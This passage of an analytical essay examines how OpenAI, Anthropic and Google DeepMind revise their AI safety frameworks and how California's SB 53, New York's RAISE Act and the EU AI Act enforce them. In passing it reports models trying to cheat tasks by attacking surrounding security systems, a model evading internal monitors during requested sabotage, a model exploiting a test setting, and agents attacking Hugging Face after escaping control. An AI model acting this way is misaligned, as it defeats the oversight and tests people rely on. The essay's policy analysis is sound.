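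A better defense is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and the announcement listed new ones. But on that reading, OpenAI can end a halt by writing a standard, and it decides how demanding the standard is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said that the safeguards sections generally didn't specify how much assurance was needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

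OpenAI had some good evidence for its September decision. It tested models on very hard tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. When researchers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Reasonable people could disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" reduced the risk.

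None of these announcements invokes the exception for rivals. OpenAI justified the release under the ordinary standard. OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary review, so outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the decision. It's also unclear whether any rival had a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, so OpenAI may not have been able to use the exception.

OpenAI kept adding safeguards after the release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes measures that the company published on November 18. OpenAI now trains models in environments cut off from the internet, automatically stops work if a model reaches the internet anyway, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

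### Revisions close to a release

The May 2025 change to Anthropic's security standard looked suspicious because it came eight days before the company had to meet it. OpenAI published the second version of its framework on April 15, 2025, one day before it released o3 and o4-mini. According to the models' system card, or safety report, this was the first launch under the new rules. OpenAI found that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked categories.

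OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the 2023 version's Critical level covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. When asked about OpenAI's argument, o3 called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended putting persuasion back on at least a research list. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject by covering harmful manipulation in its framework for Californian and European law, though it still prefers to handle most manipulation by monitoring models after release.

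The Decoder noted that the 2025 revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. That makes the timing look worse, but OpenAI releases models so often that almost any revision will come close to a launch. Asking whether a change affected the verdict on the next model is more useful. This is hard to answer for persuasion because OpenAI no longer had to rate o3 against a persuasion threshold.

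The question is easier to answer for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two biology tests it had been using to look for Critical abilities, kept one and added three. It gives results for all of them:

| Biology test | Status | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the protein design that binds to its target | Retired | 30% | 0% |
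| Designing DNA that beats a free tool's designs | Retired | 90% | 11.27% |
| Predicting which altered viral shells package well | Kept | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which cells bat coronaviruses enter | New | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus evolves (lower is better) | New | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of every threshold, old and new, so it would not have been rated Critical in biology under the old tests either. OpenAI's reasons for retiring those tests are also plausible. In the protein test, some early versions of the model worked out from the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings that there was exactly one right answer. The DNA test compared designs with another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory results. OpenAI says it was already working on replacements before it began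 testing Astra.

OpenAI also replaced several cybersecurity tests, two of them because models had become too good at them for the results to be informative. It then gave Astra the stricter of its two cybersecurity ratings. If OpenAI had chosen tests to avoid inconvenient results, one would expect the more lenient rating.

OpenAI's new biology thresholds may cause more trouble later. The company calls them preliminary, based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. If OpenAI raised a threshold just after a model crossed it, present bias would be a more plausible explanation.

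Google DeepMind allows itself a similar adjustment. It sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels to give itself time to prepare. When a model sets off an alert, Google may move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could correct a false alarm, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by moving the threshold that triggered it. Google can also make the alerts more cautious if progress is faster than expected. Some of its revisions have been stricter. The April 2026 version, for example, raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation capabilities to protect better against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

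### Overconfidence or foresight

A company that is overconfident about its future self-control would see little danger in these exceptions, just as the woman in the savings example saw no harm in deciding for herself what counted as an emergency. Google DeepMind's framework fits this view in some ways, because it lets Google use its own judgment to lower its requirements, without announcing the change publicly or keeping to a fixed minimum.

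The better evidence of overconfidence is in OpenAI's rules for Critical models. In April 2025 the company left the safeguards for such models unspecified and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later Astra may have reached it, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. This resembles putting off the hard part of a job, confident that there will be time for it later. But OpenAI may have misjudged how fast its models would improve rather than its own discipline. Pachocki's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in points to the same kind of mistake.

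The exceptions for rivals look more like foresight. OpenAI's third condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", so the company had thought about competitive pressure and tried to limit its effect. A company that never expected to be tempted would have had little reason to require a public announcement. Google DeepMind also warned that some of its protections would be worth much less if other companies did not adopt them. It is harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise when it has stated what the promise depends on.

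OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presents the slowdown the same way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outran safety. The 2023 framework supports this, but a statement made after the slowdown can't show how confident Altman had been beforehand that the company would follow through.

However, an exception written with foresight can still be unsafe, because a company may foresee the pressure and want to be free to give in to it. OpenAI's conditions are evidence against that motive, although the company could avoid them by using its ordinary review. Google's allowance for rivals has no such conditions, and it seems too deliberate to be an oversight. Google most likely did not want to pay for protections that its competitors lacked, which is a different problem from overestimating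 its own restraint.

The way the companies use these exceptions could provide better evidence than the wording. If OpenAI expected to need its exception only rarely but invoked it for one model after another, it probably overrated its own restraint. It probably judged its restraint well if it kept its safeguards when it could easily have justified lowering them. The rewritten framework may provide evidence sooner. Now that OpenAI knows the consequences of a delay, it could specify the safeguards a Critical model needs before the next one arrives, or it could replace the word "halt" with a less demanding term.

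## California's law holding AI companies to their published policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Companies still write their own safety commitments, but the state can now fine them for breaking these. For example, California can fine OpenAI for ignoring the word "halt" in its framework while it remains, though the company may yet replace it. If overconfident companies set themselves penalties that are too weak, a law like this could supply a stronger one.

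### What companies must do

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

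The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including:

- the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow
- reviews before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- assessments by outsiders
- protection of unreleased models against theft
- risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight

The law doesn't set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough. For example, a company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require a minimum number of assessments.

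Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

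The law protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Employees who don't qualify have to rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach.

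A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

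If delaying a model by a month would cost such a company $100 million, it would take 100 maximum fines to make breaking the rule as expensive. The section on fines doesn't define how violations are counted, so a long breach might count as many violations and lead to a large total fine. But the publicity and the lawsuit would probably worry a big company more than the fine.

### Who can change the promise

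When Anthropic first promised to pause, nobody outside the company could penalize it for breaking its word. SB 53 now lets California penalize every large developer that breaks its published policies, including any that would never have volunteered for a penalty.

But the company still chooses the target, and the attorney general can't use this law to punish it for choosing an easy one. The company can also amend the target, and it has 30 days after making the change to publish it. It could apparently loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule three weeks later. This would carry some legal risk, because the company has to summarize how it followed its framework when it releases a model, and a court might decide that the published version was still binding.

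A waiting period would work better against present bias. California could require companies to publish a looser rule 30 days before relying on it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it activated the safeguards in May 2025, which would have been too late under this requirement. Changes that make a policy stricter could take effect immediately.

### An early accusation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its framework and therefore the law. The group said that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

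OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

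The case illustrates how a company can choose the lenient reading of an unclear rule when it needs one, without amending its policy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which seems right, because by then OpenAI would have had a lot to lose from the stricter reading. But OpenAI may have read the rule leniently from the start. Internal documents from when it wrote the rule would help settle this, and an outside enforcer is more likely than a watchdog to obtain them.

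### The Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious, but the state said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit it.

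The duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to follow the framework, so an attack too small to report can still be evidence that a company broke its promises.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*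 (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, but its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The remedies may be one reason. SB 53 provides for a fine when a company breaks its framework, while this lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines it seeks are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53.

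Private groups can't sue for SB 53's fines, but in November four such groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on warnings about AI from the companies and their leaders.

### New York and the European Union

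New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that brought it much closer to California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. The changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator gets broad power to make rules. The regulator may therefore be able to require more of companies' frameworks without a new law. In California,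 the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions of who is covered.

The EU's AI Act relies less on companies' promises than California's law does. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own policies say. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories still write their own safety frameworks, but they can't amend the code or the Act. The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue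 of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

While SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US agency. But the final law lets companies substitute other rules only for incident reporting, and those rules must be federal and at least as strict as California's.

### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

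A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. John similarly expected high penalties to put savers off. Large AI developers can't refuse to publish a framework, but they can make it vague or modest. If SB 53 has had this effect, frameworks should have become weaker since the law passed in September 2025.

| Change to a published framework | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|
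| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | April 2025 | Weaker |
| Anthropic narrows a security standard | May 2025 | Weaker |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause and adds regular risk reports | February 2026 | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind raises its recommended security | April 2026 | Stronger |
| OpenAI covers manipulation in a separate framework for Californian and European law | May 2026 | Stronger |

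The two clearest cases of weakening came before the law passed, so companies evidently loosen their promises even without the threat of a fine. Anthropic's February revision fits the objection better. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company dropped its commitment to pause and said its new safety goals were not hard commitments, as a company worried about being sued might. But Karnofsky had begun arguing for the rewrite a year earlier, before the law passed, and gives other reasons for it. The law may have influenced the wording without causing the change.

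OpenAI's May framework is modest evidence against this, because a company that feared enforcement would have had little reason to bring back a topic it had dropped. But a framework can cover a topic without making a strong promise about it, and OpenAI may have brought the topic back because of European law.

All three companies are subject to SB 53, so there is no comparison group. A better test would be to compare each company's documents from before and after September 2025 and count how often "will" became "may" or "aims to". If firm wording disappeared mainly from the documents that California can enforce, the objection would be much stronger.

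OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it also asked California for tougher rules that would require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warning that such rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI was already paying for much of this work, so a law would mainly raise other companies' costs. The request is consistent with the idea that competition, more than a dislike of binding rules, keeps companies from promising more on their own.

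Legal risk may discourage companies from speaking frankly more than it weakens their promises. The private lawsuit cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. METR's 2023 escape clause required an admission of danger, which a lawyer would now have good reason to advise against. SB 53 partly counters this by penalizing misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

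Even if companies do promise less, a modest promise can prevent more harm than a bold one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a bold promise would prevent 10 units of harm, but the company keeps it only one time in five, so it prevents 2 units on average. A modest promise that would prevent 3 units, and that the company keeps nine times in ten, prevents 2.7 on average. The bold promise looks even worse if governments delay regulation because they believe it.

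This reply works only if the modest promise changes what the company does, since a promise to do what it would have done anyway is easy to keep and prevents nothing. SB 53 makes companies more likely to keep their promises but doesn't require the promises to be worth much. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law sets a very low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed.

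*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies. On that view, even a modest framework is useful if the state can check what happened under it. California must start publishing annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027, but the summaries will be anonymized, so the public won't be able to tell from them which companies kept their promises.
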